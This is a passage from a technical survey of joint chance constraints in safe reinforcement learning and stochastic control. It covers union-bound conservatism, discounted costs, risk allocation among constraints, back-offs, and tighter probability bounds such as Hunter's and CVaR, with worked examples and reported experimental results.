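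The method of Ono and colleagues therefore penalizes the first policy by 0.3λ and the second by 0.2λ. The second scores better for every positive λ, and increasing λ widens the difference. With a tolerance of 0.10, the first policy satisfies the joint chance constraint, but both expected counts are above the limit. The method would reject both policies and find no solution, even though one exists. This error is still conservative, because any policy that satisfies the bound also satisfies the joint limit.

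The count also affects when an agent takes risks. A violation that lasts until the end of the episode adds more to the count if it starts early, so a policy can reduce its penalty by postponing risk. Schmid and colleagues observed this in a simulated fishery, where the goal was to catch as many fish as possible without letting the stock fall below a critical level. The count-based policy avoided penalties for most of the period and then crashed the stock near the end.

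Counting every unsafe step can have a benefit, though. In a navigation example from the same paper, a vehicle trained on the count left the restricted area as fast as possible after entering it. Under the exact joint constraint, a vehicle that has already entered has no safety reason to leave. If time in the area does harm, penalising every step there makes sense. But the designer could then base the limit on that harm, instead of using a limit of δ that comes from approximating the joint constraint.

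Schmid and colleagues also note that the conservatism disappears as the achievable safety approaches one. This follows from the fact that an episode can contain at most mT breaches:

joint violation probability ≤ E[N] ≤ mT × joint violation probability.

If a policy never breaks a condition, its probability of violation and its expected count are both zero. A stricter tolerance limits the bound's absolute error more tightly, but it doesn't make the bound more accurate in relative terms. For example, a robot that enters the zone on one delivery in a thousand and stays for 20 steps has an expected count of 0.02, which is 20 times the true probability.

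### Discounted counts

Many reinforcement learning algorithms discount costs as they do rewards, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. The union bound does not hold for discounted costs, because the expected discounted count of breaches can be smaller than the probability of a violation. With γ = 0.99, a breach at step 100 adds about 0.37 to the discounted count, and a breach at step 1,000 adds about 0.00004. A policy that always breaks a condition at step 1,000, and at no other step, would therefore easily meet a limit of 0.10, even though its violation probability is 1.

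This mistake is easy to make because the standard formulation includes discounting. The survey by Wachi and colleagues uses a discount factor below 1 to define its constraints on total cost and on visits to unsafe states, but its proof that the number of visits bounds the joint violation probability requires a factor of 1.

A discounted count does give a valid bound if we divide it by the smallest weight involved. Every breach up to step T has a weight of at least γ^T, so

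P(any violation up to step T) ≤ discounted expected count / γ^T.

For a joint tolerance of 0.10 with γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the discounted count must stay below about 0.000004. A breach at the start has a weight of 1, so a policy whose only risk is at the start could violate a condition in at most about four episodes in a million.

Paternain and colleagues build this factor into their theorem for discounted problems, which guarantees safety only up to a chosen step T_i. To ensure that a solution exists, they assume there is a policy whose probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most γ^(T_i) × (1 − γ) × δ_i. With the same numbers, this bound is about one in 23 million, so the theorem, though correct, is hard to use for long episodes.

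Their obstacle experiment was itself discounted, with γ = 0.95. Without any further tightening, a discounted average safety of 0.999 permits a discounted count of 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02. Dividing by 0.95^50 gives a bound of 0.26 on the probability of hitting a given obstacle in the first 50 steps. The trained agent may well have been far safer than the 0.999 figure alone guarantees, and the trajectories plotted in the paper avoid all the obstacles.

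A discounted count has a direct interpretation when the episode has no fixed length and instead continues after each step with probability γ. The chance that it reaches step t is γ^t, so the discounted count equals the ordinary expected count over an episode of random length. Limiting this count to δ keeps the probability of a violation before the episode ends within δ. For γ = 0.99, such an episode lasts 100 steps on average, so the limit gives little assurance for a mission that must run for 1,000.

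For a mission of fixed length, the simplest remedy is to leave the safety cost undiscounted. The reward can still be discounted, but the balance between reward and safety then changes over time, so the best action may depend on the step as well as the state. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* handles this by adding the current value of γ^t to the state.

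### Cost limits that are too large

Even without discounting, a limit on the expected number of breaches per episode restricts the joint violation probability only if the limit is below 1, because a policy that breaches exactly once in every episode has an expected count of 1. The car task's budget of 25 units per episode is far too large to restrict that probability.

Such a budget does limit how often very bad episodes occur. By Markov's inequality, if the average is at most 25 units, at most a quarter of episodes can reach 100 units. This limit may be useful if damage accumulates, but it doesn't limit the probability of a first breach.

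The same problem can be hard to see when limits are expressed as rates. A requirement that the agent be unsafe in at most 1% of steps allows an average of ten breaches in a 1,000-step episode. To guarantee a joint violation probability of at most 0.10, the designer would have to limit breaches to an average of one in every 10,000 steps.

The bound also depends on the size of each cost. Some tasks assign a small cost to a mild violation and a larger cost to a serious one. If a mild violation has a cost of only 0.2, a limit of 0.10 on the expected cost allows a mild violation in half of all episodes. The designer can restore the bound by either assigning every violation a cost of at least one or multiplying the limit by the smallest cost a violation can have. If that cost is 0.2, the limit becomes 0.02, which keeps the violation probability within 0.10.

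## Dividing the tolerance among constraints

Under the union bound, a designer can keep the joint violation probability within δ by giving each condition i its own limit δ_i, as long as these limits sum to at most δ. With a tolerance of 0.10 and two conditions, for example, the limits could be 0.05 and 0.05, or 0.08 and 0.02. Control engineers call this division risk allocation. Every such division gives the same joint guarantee, but different divisions allow different policies, so the designer can pick the one that allows the most reward.

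Equal shares of δ/m are the simplest choice and require no knowledge of the task. For the delivery robot, they limit the probability of entering the restricted zone (A) to 0.05 and the probability of running out of battery (B) to 0.05. If the robot can't choose its route at random, only the slow route satisfies both limits, and it earns 5. If it can, the best policy takes the slow or the fast route with equal probability and earns 7.5. This policy uses up both shares, but its joint violation probability is only 0.07, because the 3% of deliveries that break both conditions count against both shares.

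| Share for A | Share for B | Best policy | Reward | P(A or B broken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | Slow | 5 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Slow or fast, by coin toss | 7.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | Middle | 8 | 0.10 |

A bad division can make a solvable problem infeasible. With shares of 0.09 and 0.01, no policy qualifies, because every route drains the battery in at least 2% of deliveries.

Early planning methods based on the union bound gave each constraint an equal share of the tolerance. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* attributes much of their remaining conservatism to this choice. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* gives the example of a vehicle that must avoid certain regions. Fixed shares reserve as much tolerance for a distant region as for one right beside the vehicle.

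### Equal multipliers at the best division

To find the best shares, write V(δ_1, …, δ_m) for the highest expected reward that any policy can earn under the separate limits. The multiplier λ_i is the rate at which V rises as δ_i increases. If we take a small amount ε of tolerance from condition j and give it to condition i, the reward changes by about

(λ_i − λ_j) × ε.

The transfer helps whenever λ_i is larger than λ_j. At the best division no transfer can help, so every condition with a positive share has the same multiplier. A condition whose limit does not restrict the policy has a multiplier of zero. Its spare tolerance is wasted if any other condition has a positive multiplier.

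We can check this on the delivery robot, starting from equal shares. Moving 0.01 from the battery to the zone gives limits of 0.06 for the zone and 0.04 for the battery. The best policy then takes the slow, middle and fast routes with probability one-third each and earns 7.67, a gain of 0.17. Moving 0.01 the other way reduces the reward by 0.83. Tolerance should therefore move from the battery to the zone until the zone has 0.08 and the battery has 0.02, where the battery's share can't be reduced any further. At these shares, the middle route is the best choice for any common multiplier between about 33.3 and 50, and the search in the previous section ended at the lower end of this range.

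The Lagrangian method estimates these rates as a by-product, since it learns a multiplier for each constraint. In the obstacle experiment by Paternain and colleagues, the multiplier for the hardest obstacle ended about two and a half times as large as the one for the easiest. If these estimates are accurate, slightly loosening the limit for the hardest obstacle and tightening the one for the easiest by the same amount would have increased the reward.

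### One limit on the total

A single constraint on the expected number of breaches makes this division automatically. It has only one multiplier, so it penalizes every breach equally, whichever condition is broken. The best policy under this constraint is also the best over all possible divisions. If a policy's violation probabilities p_1, …, p_m sum to at most δ, the shares δ_i = p_i are valid and allow that policy. Conversely, any policy that meets a valid set of shares also meets the limit on the sum. For the robot, the best policy is the middle route, and its violation probabilities give the shares, 0.08 and 0.02. If the constraint counts breaches of every condition at every step, the same argument shows that it also divides the tolerance over time.

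This is why Tech Briefs can call risk allocation a key idea behind Ono and colleagues' dynamic programming method, although the planner never sets a share of the risk.

Explicit shares are still necessary in some cases. Some solvers need a separate limit for each condition before they can calculate a safety margin. A designer may also want a stricter limit on the more serious harm, which the summed constraint cannot express. Explicit shares also help when different people test or certify different conditions.

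Tolerance can also be divided among several agents that plan separately. Williams and Ono (2009) proposed a market-based algorithm for this in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement*. Tâtonnement is economists' term for raising a price while demand exceeds supply and lowering it while supply exceeds demand. When the good is tolerance, its price is the multiplier. Agents that all face the same price satisfy the equal-multiplier rule without having to reveal their whole planning problems to each other.

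### Back-offs for normally distributed errors

In control problems, the shares usually determine back-offs. Suppose that condition i requires a quantity g_i to stay at or below zero, and that g_i varies around its planned value with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of σ_i. To limit the violation probability to δ_i, the plan must keep g_i below zero by a back-off of

b_i = σ_i × z(δ_i),

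where z(δ_i) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability δ_i. For instance, z(0.05) is about 1.64 and z(0.025) is about 1.96. A smaller share requires a larger back-off.

Suppose two conditions have standard deviations of 1 and 4, the total tolerance is 0.05, and each unit of back-off carries a penalty of 1.

| Share 1 | Share 2 | Back-off 1 | Back-off 2 | Total cost |
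|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 1.96 | 7.84 | 9.80 |
| 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 2.33 | 7.00 | 9.33 |
| 0.0082 | 0.0418 | 2.40 | 6.92 | 9.32 |
| 0.0418 | 0.0082 | 1.73 | 9.60 | 11.33 |

The third row is the best division, and we can find it with the equal-multiplier rule. A little more tolerance for condition i reduces its back-off at a rate of σ_i/φ(z(δ_i)), where φ is the standard normal density. With equal shares, the rates are about 17 for the first condition and 68 for the second, so tolerance should move from the first to the second until both rates are about 45. A condition's rate grows without limit as its share approaches zero, so the best division gives some tolerance to every condition whose back-off reduces the reward.

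The saving over equal shares is only about 5%, and the rough division in the second row achieves nearly all of it. The division has little effect with normal distributions because z grows slowly as the share shrinks. With 100 conditions and a total tolerance of 0.05, an equal share is 0.0005, which requires a back-off of 3.29 standard deviations. A single condition with the whole tolerance would require 1.64, so a share 100 times smaller only doubles the back-off. The division matters more when some conditions can be satisfied without worsening the objective, as is common over a long path, because equal division wastes the shares given to those conditions.

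### Iterative risk allocation

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, illustrate this waste with a racing car that must limit its probability of hitting a wall. A margin of the same width everywhere forces the car to take corners widely. A good driver keeps a narrow margin at the corner, where going close to the wall saves time, and a wide one along the straight, where it does not. Their method, iterative risk allocation, finds such a division in five steps:

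1. Give every constraint at every time step an equal share.
2. Convert the shares into back-offs and find the best plan that respects them.
3. Check which constraints are active, meaning that the plan touches the back-off. If all or none of them are active, stop.
4. For each inactive constraint, calculate the probability p_i that the current plan breaks it, which is smaller than δ_i. Reduce the share to αδ_i + (1 − α)p_i, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
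5. Divide the freed tolerance equally among the active constraints, then return to step 2 unless the plan has stopped improving.

Suppose three constraints start with shares of 0.02 each, and only the first is active. The plan breaks the other two with probabilities 0.004 and 0.010. With α = 0.5, their shares fall to 0.012 and 0.015. This frees 0.013, so the first constraint's share rises to 0.033, and the total is still 0.06.

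The plan never gets worse from one round to the next. Step 4 leaves the current plan feasible, since no share falls below the probability that the plan needs, and step 5 only loosens constraints. But the method may stop before it reaches the best division, because it moves tolerance from constraints with a multiplier of zero to the others and never compares two positive multipliers. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 4, both back-offs raise the cost, so both constraints are active from the start, and iterative risk allocation would stop at equal shares and a cost of 9.80. Ono and Williams acknowledge that their algorithm does not guarantee the best division.

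Ono and Williams tested their method in simulation on an underwater vehicle that had to follow the seafloor of Monterey Bay as closely as possible. The vehicle planned 20 steps of five seconds each, with a tolerance of 0.05 for hitting the bottom at any step. The resulting plan had an average altitude measure of 55.2 and a violation probability of 0.037, and took 4.1 seconds to compute. Ellipsoidal relaxation, an older method with a very cautious bound, gave an altitude measure of 99.3 and a violation probability below 0.00001. Particle control, which optimises the plan against a sample of simulated disturbances, gave 51.1 but took 481 seconds and had a violation probability of 0.085, above the tolerance. From this, they conclude that their plan was within 10% of the best possible. This is plausible but not proven, because a plan that exceeds the tolerance isn't necessarily better than the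 best plan that respects it.

In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams repeated the comparison on 237 randomly generated problems, again with a tolerance of 0.05. Each problem had an upper and a lower limit on position over a planning horizon of ten steps, and the aim was to minimise control effort. They added a subgradient method, which is slower but converges to the best division if run long enough. They stopped it after 300 rounds. The table shows averages over all the problems.

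| Method | Control effort | Time in seconds | Joint violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.0906 | 0.33 | 0.0378 |
| Subgradient method with shrinking steps | 0.0978 | 26.4 | 0.0183 |
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 0.3502 | 0.05 | below 0.00001 |
| Particle control | 0.0959 | 212.2 | 0.0281 |

In the few problems where a subgradient method found a better plan, the difference was less than 0.01, so iterative risk allocation is a good practical choice for problems like these. But neither study reports a result for equal shares under the union bound. Ellipsoidal relaxation also divides the risk evenly, but its bound is much looser, so it's unclear how much of the large gap between it and iterative risk allocation is due to the choice of shares.

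The violation probability of 0.0378 is still below the tolerance of 0.05. Once a plan has used up every share, any remaining gap comes from double counting, which a better division of the tolerance cannot fix.

### When the choice of shares is a convex problem

Choosing the shares is much easier when the problem is convex. In a convex problem, averaging two feasible solutions gives another feasible solution that is at least as good as their average. A division that no small transfer can improve is therefore the best overall, so a search cannot get stuck at a worse one.

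Ono and Williams prove that choosing the shares is a convex problem if the system is linear, the disturbances are normal, the constraints are linear and must all hold together, the cost is convex, and the tolerance is at most 0.5. The main step uses the fact that z is a convex function of the share for shares up to 0.5, so the back-off for the average of two shares is no larger than the average of their back-offs. If two plans are each feasible under their own division, the average of the plans is therefore feasible under the average of the divisions.

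A similar argument works for reinforcement learning if the agent can choose between policies at random before each episode. Suppose one policy satisfies one set of shares and another satisfies a second set. An agent that tosses a fair coin between them has the average of their rewards and the average of their violation probabilities, so it satisfies the average of the two sets. This holds without assuming normal errors or linear dynamics. Choosing the shares is therefore a convex problem in principle, but training a neural network is not, so the algorithm may not find the best policy for a given set of shares.

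Without randomisation, the reward can jump as the shares change. If the delivery robot must commit to one route, it earns 5 with equal shares and still earns 5 when the zone's share rises to 0.06 or 0.07. The middle route becomes available only at 0.08, where the reward rises to 8. A search that tries small transfers from equal shares would find no gain in either direction and stop.

Obstacles also make the problem non-convex, because a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of the two paths may go through it. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* handles this with branch and bound. The planner splits the problem into cases, such as passing on the left, and solves a convex problem in each case to choose the shares. It discards groups of cases once it can show that none of them contains the best plan.

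### Learned controllers with back-offs

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can also use back-offs, but there is usually no formula for the spread of its future states. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) estimate this spread from simulation in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*. They first train a policy without back-offs and simulate many runs. For each constraint at each step, the initial back-off is the distance from the average constraint value to a high quantile, a value that only a small share of the runs exceed. They then multiply all the back-offs for constraint j by a factor γ_j and train the policy again, with a penalty for crossing the tightened limits.

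The factors come from Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of earlier trials and uses it to choose the next. After each training run, the algorithm simulates the new policy repeatedly and counts the simulations in which every constraint holds at every step. It looks for factors that bring a cautious estimate of this joint probability as close as possible to the required level. Each trial starts from the previous policy to save time. The examples took at most 13 trials.

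The case studies in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* concern a bioreactor in which cyanobacteria produce phycocyanin, a natural colorant. In the first, the controller sets the light intensity and the inflow of nitrate, and the model's parameters are uncertain by 10%. The constraints limit the nitrate concentration and the ratio of product to biomass at every step. Both constraints must hold together over the whole batch with probability 0.99, at a confidence level of 99%.

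This approach does not divide the tolerance. The algorithm counts whole runs, so a run that breaks both constraints counts once, which avoids the double counting of the union bound. But the algorithm must still choose how cautious to be about each constraint, because many pairs of factors can give the same joint probability. For example, a large back-off for nitrate with a small one for the ratio can give the same result as the reverse. The search scores a pair only by how close its joint probability is to the target, so it does not favor the pair with the higher reward.

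Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021) add the reward to this score in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*. Their task is to produce lutein, another pigment, from microalgae in a six-step batch. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, to data from 32 simulated batches and train the policy on that model. The three constraints cap the biomass, keep enough nitrate for the cells to grow and limit the ratio of lutein to biomass.

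Mowbray and colleagues start from equal shares, giving each constraint a third of a total tolerance of 0.001. They set the initial back-offs with the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and variance. For a share δ_i, it requires a back-off of √((1 − δ_i)/δ_i) standard deviations. Small shares therefore need much larger back-offs than they would under a normal distribution; a share of 0.00033 needs about 55 standard deviations instead of 3.4. They consider these back-offs too conservative and use Bayesian optimisation to choose a factor between 0 and 1 by which to multiply each one.

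Once these factors shrink the back-offs, the inequality no longer guarantees that each constraint stays within its share of the tolerance, and the evidence for safety comes from simulated runs. The researchers compared their policy with two controllers that ignore uncertainty. Dynamic optimisation computes all the actions in advance, while nonlinear model predictive control replans after every step. Each result comes from 500 simulated runs, and the range for dynamic optimisation covers four starting conditions.

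| Controller | Average objective | Runs that satisfied every constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with back-offs | 15.23 | 100% |
| Dynamic optimisation | 16.61 to 16.68 | 4.8% to 6.8% |
| Nonlinear model predictive control | 11.58 | 14.8% |

Compared with dynamic optimisation, the learned policy did 8 to 9% worse on the objective but went from breaking a constraint in most runs to breaking none. Model predictive control did worse on both measures because it often found no feasible action near the limits. Since neither alternative uses a safety margin, the comparison shows that back-offs are useful here, but not that this division of them is the best. Mowbray and colleagues note that the alternatives are not the best available methods.

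Five hundred runs are also too few to confirm a violation probability of 0.001. A policy that violated a constraint in 0.5% of runs would have about an 8% chance of completing all 500 without a violation.

The score that combines reward and safety also penalizes small safety shortfalls only lightly. It multiplies the reward, after a small deduction for its variability, by exp(−U), where U is the squared difference between the estimated joint probability of satisfying the constraints and its target of 0.999. If the estimate is 0.90, U is about 0.01, so the score falls by only about 1%. The search could therefore prefer a policy that breaks a constraint in 10% of runs if its reward were 2% higher. This did not happen in the reported experiment, and a larger weight on U would make it less likely. A designer who wants a firm limit could instead reject every policy whose estimate falls below the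 target and choose the remaining policy with the highest reward.

### Choosing shares while the controller runs

Model predictive control plans over a limited horizon, carries out the first action and then plans again from the new state. The best shares change as the system moves, so it makes sense to choose them again in every plan. The controller can also choose its feedback law, the rule by which later actions in the plan correct for disturbances. Stronger corrections reduce the spread of future states and therefore the back-offs.

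Choosing the shares and the feedback law together is difficult because the back-off is not convex, even for small shares. It is the product of the standard deviation, which depends on the feedback law, and z(δ_i), which depends on the share. Earlier methods often fixed the shares to avoid this problem. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), which controls the spread of the state as well as its average, instead uses a two-stage iterative algorithm. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* argues that such methods hold one choice fixed while improving the other, and may not converge even to a locally best solution.

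The 2026 paper instead prepares a list of feedback laws in advance. At each planning step, the controller jointly chooses a law from the list and the shares. For a fixed law, the standard deviations are known, so choosing the shares is again a convex problem if there are no obstacles. The controller could solve this problem for every law, but branch and bound can find the best combination with less computation. To make this possible, the paper rewrites the constraint in three alternative ways, which are convex for shares up to about 0.08, 0.16 and 0.24 respectively. It also replaces the function z with close approximations that standard solvers can handle. The paper tests the method on a simulated vehicle that must reach a target region, with and without an obstacle in the way.

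The result is the best law on the list, up to the error in these approximations, but a law outside the list might do better. A longer list reduces this loss but takes more computation.

The guarantee also covers only one planning horizon. Because the controller plans again after each step, it can start every new plan with the full tolerance. In the worst case, each plan could assign a tolerance of 0.05 entirely to its first step. Every plan would satisfy its joint constraint, but if the violations were independent, the system would break a condition in about 40% of ten-step missions. To limit the probability over the whole mission, the designer can set a total tolerance of δ and subtract each step's share when the controller carries out that step. Later plans divide only what is left. By the union bound, the joint violation probability for the mission stays within δ, even if each plan divides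 the remaining tolerance differently.

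## Tighter bounds that use how violations coincide

The union bound puts the fast route's joint violation probability at 0.16 instead of 0.10, because deliveries that break both conditions count twice. To correct the count, a designer must know how often the violations coincide as well as how often each happens.

### Inclusion–exclusion

Let A_i be the event that the agent breaks condition i at some point in the episode. Write S_1 for the sum of the probabilities P(A_i), S_2 for the sum of P(A_i and A_j) over all pairs of conditions, S_3 for the same sum over triples, and so on. The inclusion–exclusion formula gives the joint violation probability exactly:

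P(A_1 or … or A_m) = S_1 − S_2 + S_3 − … ± S_m.

For the fast route, this is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. With ten conditions, the formula uses 1,023 separate probabilities, and designers rarely know more than the pairwise ones. Under the Bonferroni inequalities, stopping early after an odd term, such as S_1 or S_3, gives an upper bound, and stopping after an even term gives a lower bound. The first inequality is the union bound, which is why optimisation papers often call it the Bonferroni approximation.

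Suppose an agent breaks each of three conditions with probability 0.05, and both conditions in each pair with probability 0.03. Then S_1 = 0.15 and S_2 = 0.09, so the probability that it breaks at least one condition is between 0.06 and 0.15. The lower bound is loose because an episode that breaks all three conditions contributes 3 − 3 = 0 to it. With more conditions, an episode that breaks five contributes 5 − 10 = −5, so the lower bound can easily fall below zero when violations cluster.

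### Hunter's bound

We can get a better upper bound by subtracting only some of the overlaps. Draw a point for each condition and a line for each pair whose overlap we subtract. Hunter's bound requires the lines to form a spanning tree, which connects all the points without closing a loop:

joint violation probability ≤ S_1 − sum of P(A_i and A_j) over the lines of the tree.

This works because an episode that breaks at least one condition still counts at least once after the subtraction. If it breaks k conditions, it adds k to the count, and the subtraction removes one for each line that joins two of the k corresponding points. These lines contain no loop, so there are at most k − 1 of them. Averaging over episodes gives the bound.

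With three conditions the tree has two lines, so the bound is 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09. The joint probability equals 0.09 if every episode that breaks two of the conditions also breaks the third, so no smaller upper bound is possible from these figures. The Dawson–Sankoff inequality, a sharper lower bound that uses only S_1 and S_2, gives 0.07.

When the overlaps differ, the best tree is the one with the largest total. We can find it by adding pairs from the largest overlap to the smallest, skipping any pair that would close a loop. With overlaps of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, we subtract 0.07 and the bound falls to 0.08. Every other tree also gives a valid bound, so a designer who doesn't know some of the overlaps can underestimate them or treat them as zero. Overestimating an overlap can make the bound too low.

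### Overlaps from an old policy

A designer can easily overestimate the overlap when the policy changes. Suppose the robot's tolerance is 0.14, and the designer measures the overlap of 0.06 on the fast route and subtracts it from the count for every route. The express route then scores 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14, which appears to meet the tolerance, and the algorithm selects it because it earns the highest reward. But its failures never coincide, so it breaks a condition on 20% of deliveries. Training tends to find such errors because it searches for high-reward policies whose estimated risk is within the limit.

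An old estimate is still useful if the policy has changed very little. If the new policy chooses a different action from the old one with probability at most η at each of the T steps in an episode, at most a fraction Tη of episodes turn out differently, so no overlap can fall by more than Tη. The designer can subtract Tη from each overlap before using it. In an episode of 100 steps, though, this subtraction reduces an overlap of 0.06 to zero when η is only 0.0006.

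Some violations coincide under every policy. If the restricted zone contains a smaller danger area, the robot can't enter the danger area without also entering the zone. The overlap then equals the probability of entering the danger area, so Hunter's bound removes the danger area's term from the sum of violation probabilities.

The designer has to remeasure any other overlap under the current policy. If this requires simulating episodes, the pairwise bounds add little, because the designer can directly count how many of those episodes contain a violation. The bounds are more useful when a model gives the probability of each pair of violations without simulation.

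### Collisions along a robot's path

In *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, Patil and Tanaka (2021) bounded the collision risk for a robot that follows a fixed plan with a linear feedback controller. Normally distributed noise affects the robot's motion and sensors. Its positions at any two steps therefore have a known joint distribution, which the researchers used to calculate the probability of a collision at both steps. Their bounds use the overlap between collisions at different steps, rather than between violations of different constraints. They compared several bounds with 100,000 simulated runs for each of 100 paths through randomly generated obstacles.

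| Estimate of the collision probability | Mean absolute error | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 (reference) | 46.83 |
| Union bound | 40.59% | 0.01 |
| Kwerel's upper bound | 38.15% | 2.43 |
| Kounias's upper bound | 13.34% | 2.42 |
| Hunter's bound, best tree | 8.63% | 2.41 |
| Hunter's bound, successive steps only | 10.25% | 0.18 |
| Dawson–Sankoff lower bound | 16.74% | 2.44 |

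Kwerel's bound subtracts 2/n times S_2 from the union bound, where n is the number of events. The result is the average of Hunter's bound over all possible trees. It barely improves on the union bound here, probably because most pairs of steps are far apart and seldom both have a collision. Kounias's bound allows only trees in which one event connects to all the others.

The planner that produced these paths kept the planned positions clear of obstacles but left no margin for noise. The errors could be quite different for paths that meet a tolerance of 0.05 or 0.10.

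The version of Hunter's bound that uses only successive steps equals the expected number of times the robot enters an unsafe state. For each step, it adds the probability of being unsafe minus the probability of being unsafe both then and one step earlier. This difference is the probability of becoming unsafe at that step. If the delivery robot enters the restricted zone once on 8% of deliveries and stays for 20 steps, the union bound is 1.6 but this bound is 0.08. This bound would stay the same if the robot chose actions ten times as often, as long as it still made a single visit.

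Patil and Tanaka point out that the bound is a sum over time, so a planner could use it. A reinforcement learning agent could use it too. The cost would be 1 whenever the agent breaks at least one condition after breaking none at the previous step, so the state must record whether the previous step was safe. Training would measure this cost under the current policy, so it would not rely on overlaps measured under an earlier one. The disadvantage is that the agent incurs no further cost while it keeps breaking a condition, but incurs another unit if it returns to safety and then breaks one again.

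### Tighter bounds inside an optimisation

A tighter bound can make the optimisation much slower. Singh and Watson (2019), in *Approximating Two-Stage Chance-Constrained Programs with Classical Probability Bounds*, tested this on a planning problem with 24 hourly constraints and a joint limit. They represented the uncertainty by a sample of scenarios, which let them compute the exact optimum for comparison. With 250 strongly correlated scenarios, the union bound lost 3.3% of the objective at a tolerance of 0.01 and 8.5% at 0.03, and took about two seconds. Kwerel's bound gave no improvement within the 35-minute time limit.

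With 500 correlated scenarios and a tolerance of 0.01, Kwerel's bound recovered all of the 2.9% that the union bound lost, after 29 minutes. At a tolerance of 0.03, the solver ran out of time with Kwerel's bound, and its best plan was 9.4% below the optimum, compared with 7.3% for the union bound. A bound that is tighter in theory can therefore lead to a worse plan if the solver has to stop early.

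The losses were almost as large, at 2.7% and 7.7% with 250 scenarios, when the uncertainties in different hours were nearly uncorrelated. The planner probably makes violations coincide even when they have no common cause. It can correct the plan in each scenario at a cost, but further corrections bring no benefit once the scenario has failed in one hour. An overlap calculated in advance from the correlations would miss this effect, because it comes from the planner's decisions.

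### What independence adds

Assuming independence gains very little at small tolerances. If m conditions fail independently and each has the same violation probability, the joint probability stays within δ when each probability is at most

1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m).

If ten conditions fail independently and the total allowed failure probability is δ = 0.05, each condition can fail with probability 0.00512, compared with 0.005 under the union bound. With normal errors, this reduces the back-off from 2.576 to 2.568 standard deviations. If all ten conditions always failed together, each could fail with probability 0.05, and the back-off would be only 1.645 standard deviations. Nearly all the possible gain therefore depends on strong positive dependence between violations.

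Assuming independence can also be unsafe. For the express route, it gives a joint violation probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, but the true value is 0.20. The product rule does have versions that hold for dependent conditions, in which the probability of satisfying all the conditions is at least the product of their separate probabilities:

- Šidák's inequality covers jointly normal quantities with any correlations, if each must stay within a symmetric interval around its mean. The Gaussian correlation inequality, which Thomas Royen proved in 2014, extends this to all convex sets that are symmetric around the mean.
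- Slepian's inequality implies the same result for one-sided limits on jointly normal quantities, provided that none of the correlations is negative.
- For other distributions, it is enough that the quantities are "associated". This holds, for example, if each is an increasing function of the same independent random variables and has an upper limit.

A change of policy can break any of these requirements. For example, a robot might learn to take a shortcut through the restricted zone whenever its battery is low. It then enters the zone instead of running out of battery, so the two failures become negatively dependent even if the disturbances haven't changed.

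Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2019), in *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises*, rotate the coordinates of the noise so that its components become independent, even when the conditions are correlated. They then choose an interval for each component so that the product of the interval probabilities is at least 1 − δ, and require every condition to hold for all noise values inside the resulting box. The product has one factor per noise component, so adding conditions doesn't divide the tolerance further.

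For example, with two independent noise components of unit variance and a tolerance of 0.05, equal symmetric intervals each extend 2.24 standard deviations from the mean. A linear condition then needs a back-off between 2.24 and 3.16, depending on its direction but not on the number of conditions. Under the union bound with equal shares, 100 conditions would need 3.29 each, but two would need only 1.96. The box is therefore better suited to many conditions that depend on few random quantities. Li and colleagues found it less conservative than the union bound in two control examples. Their theorem assumes that decisions change the mean of the noisy quantities but not their covariance. Changing a feedback policy usually changes both, so the designer would have to recalculate the box.

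### Limiting the tail of the worst condition

Another approach works with g, the maximum of g_1, …, g_m, which is above zero when the agent breaks any condition. The conditional value-at-risk of g is the average of its worst values, here the largest fraction δ of them:

CVaR(g) = the minimum over γ of γ + E[max(g − γ, 0)]/δ.

If this average is at most zero, g exceeds zero in at most a fraction δ of episodes, so the joint chance constraint holds. An episode that breaks several conditions counts only once in the average. Geng and Xie credit Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) with developing this as part of a general method for replacing a chance constraint with a convex one. It is the least cautious choice among the functions they list for that method.

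It is still cautious, because the depth of each violation matters. With a tolerance of 0.10, the limit excludes the fast route because every delivery in its worst 10% is a violation, so their average is above zero. It excludes the middle route for the same reason, although the union bound allows that route. To pass, a policy needs enough near misses in the tail, with large enough margins, to offset its violations.

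Chen, Sim, Sun and Teo (2010) extended the approach to joint constraints. Multiplying each g_i by a positive weight before taking the maximum doesn't change which episodes contain a violation, but it does change the average. Suppose the robot is 20 watt-hours short of charge in one delivery out of 100, and in the other 99 it stays one metre clear of the zone with 30 watt-hours to spare. Without weights, the average of the worst ten values is (20 − 9)/10 = 1.1, so the policy fails. With a weight of 0.1 on the battery, the average is (2 − 9)/10 = −0.7, and the policy passes.

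Geng and Xie note that the best weights are hard to find, though Chen and colleagues give an algorithm guaranteed to improve them. Weights from an old policy remain valid after the policy changes, because any positive weights give a safe limit, but they may make the limit unnecessarily strict. The average has to come from the new policy, and an estimate from too few episodes may not be safe. Geng and Xie report that the number of samples needed is unknown. A learning agent would also have to keep the worst weighted value so far in its state.

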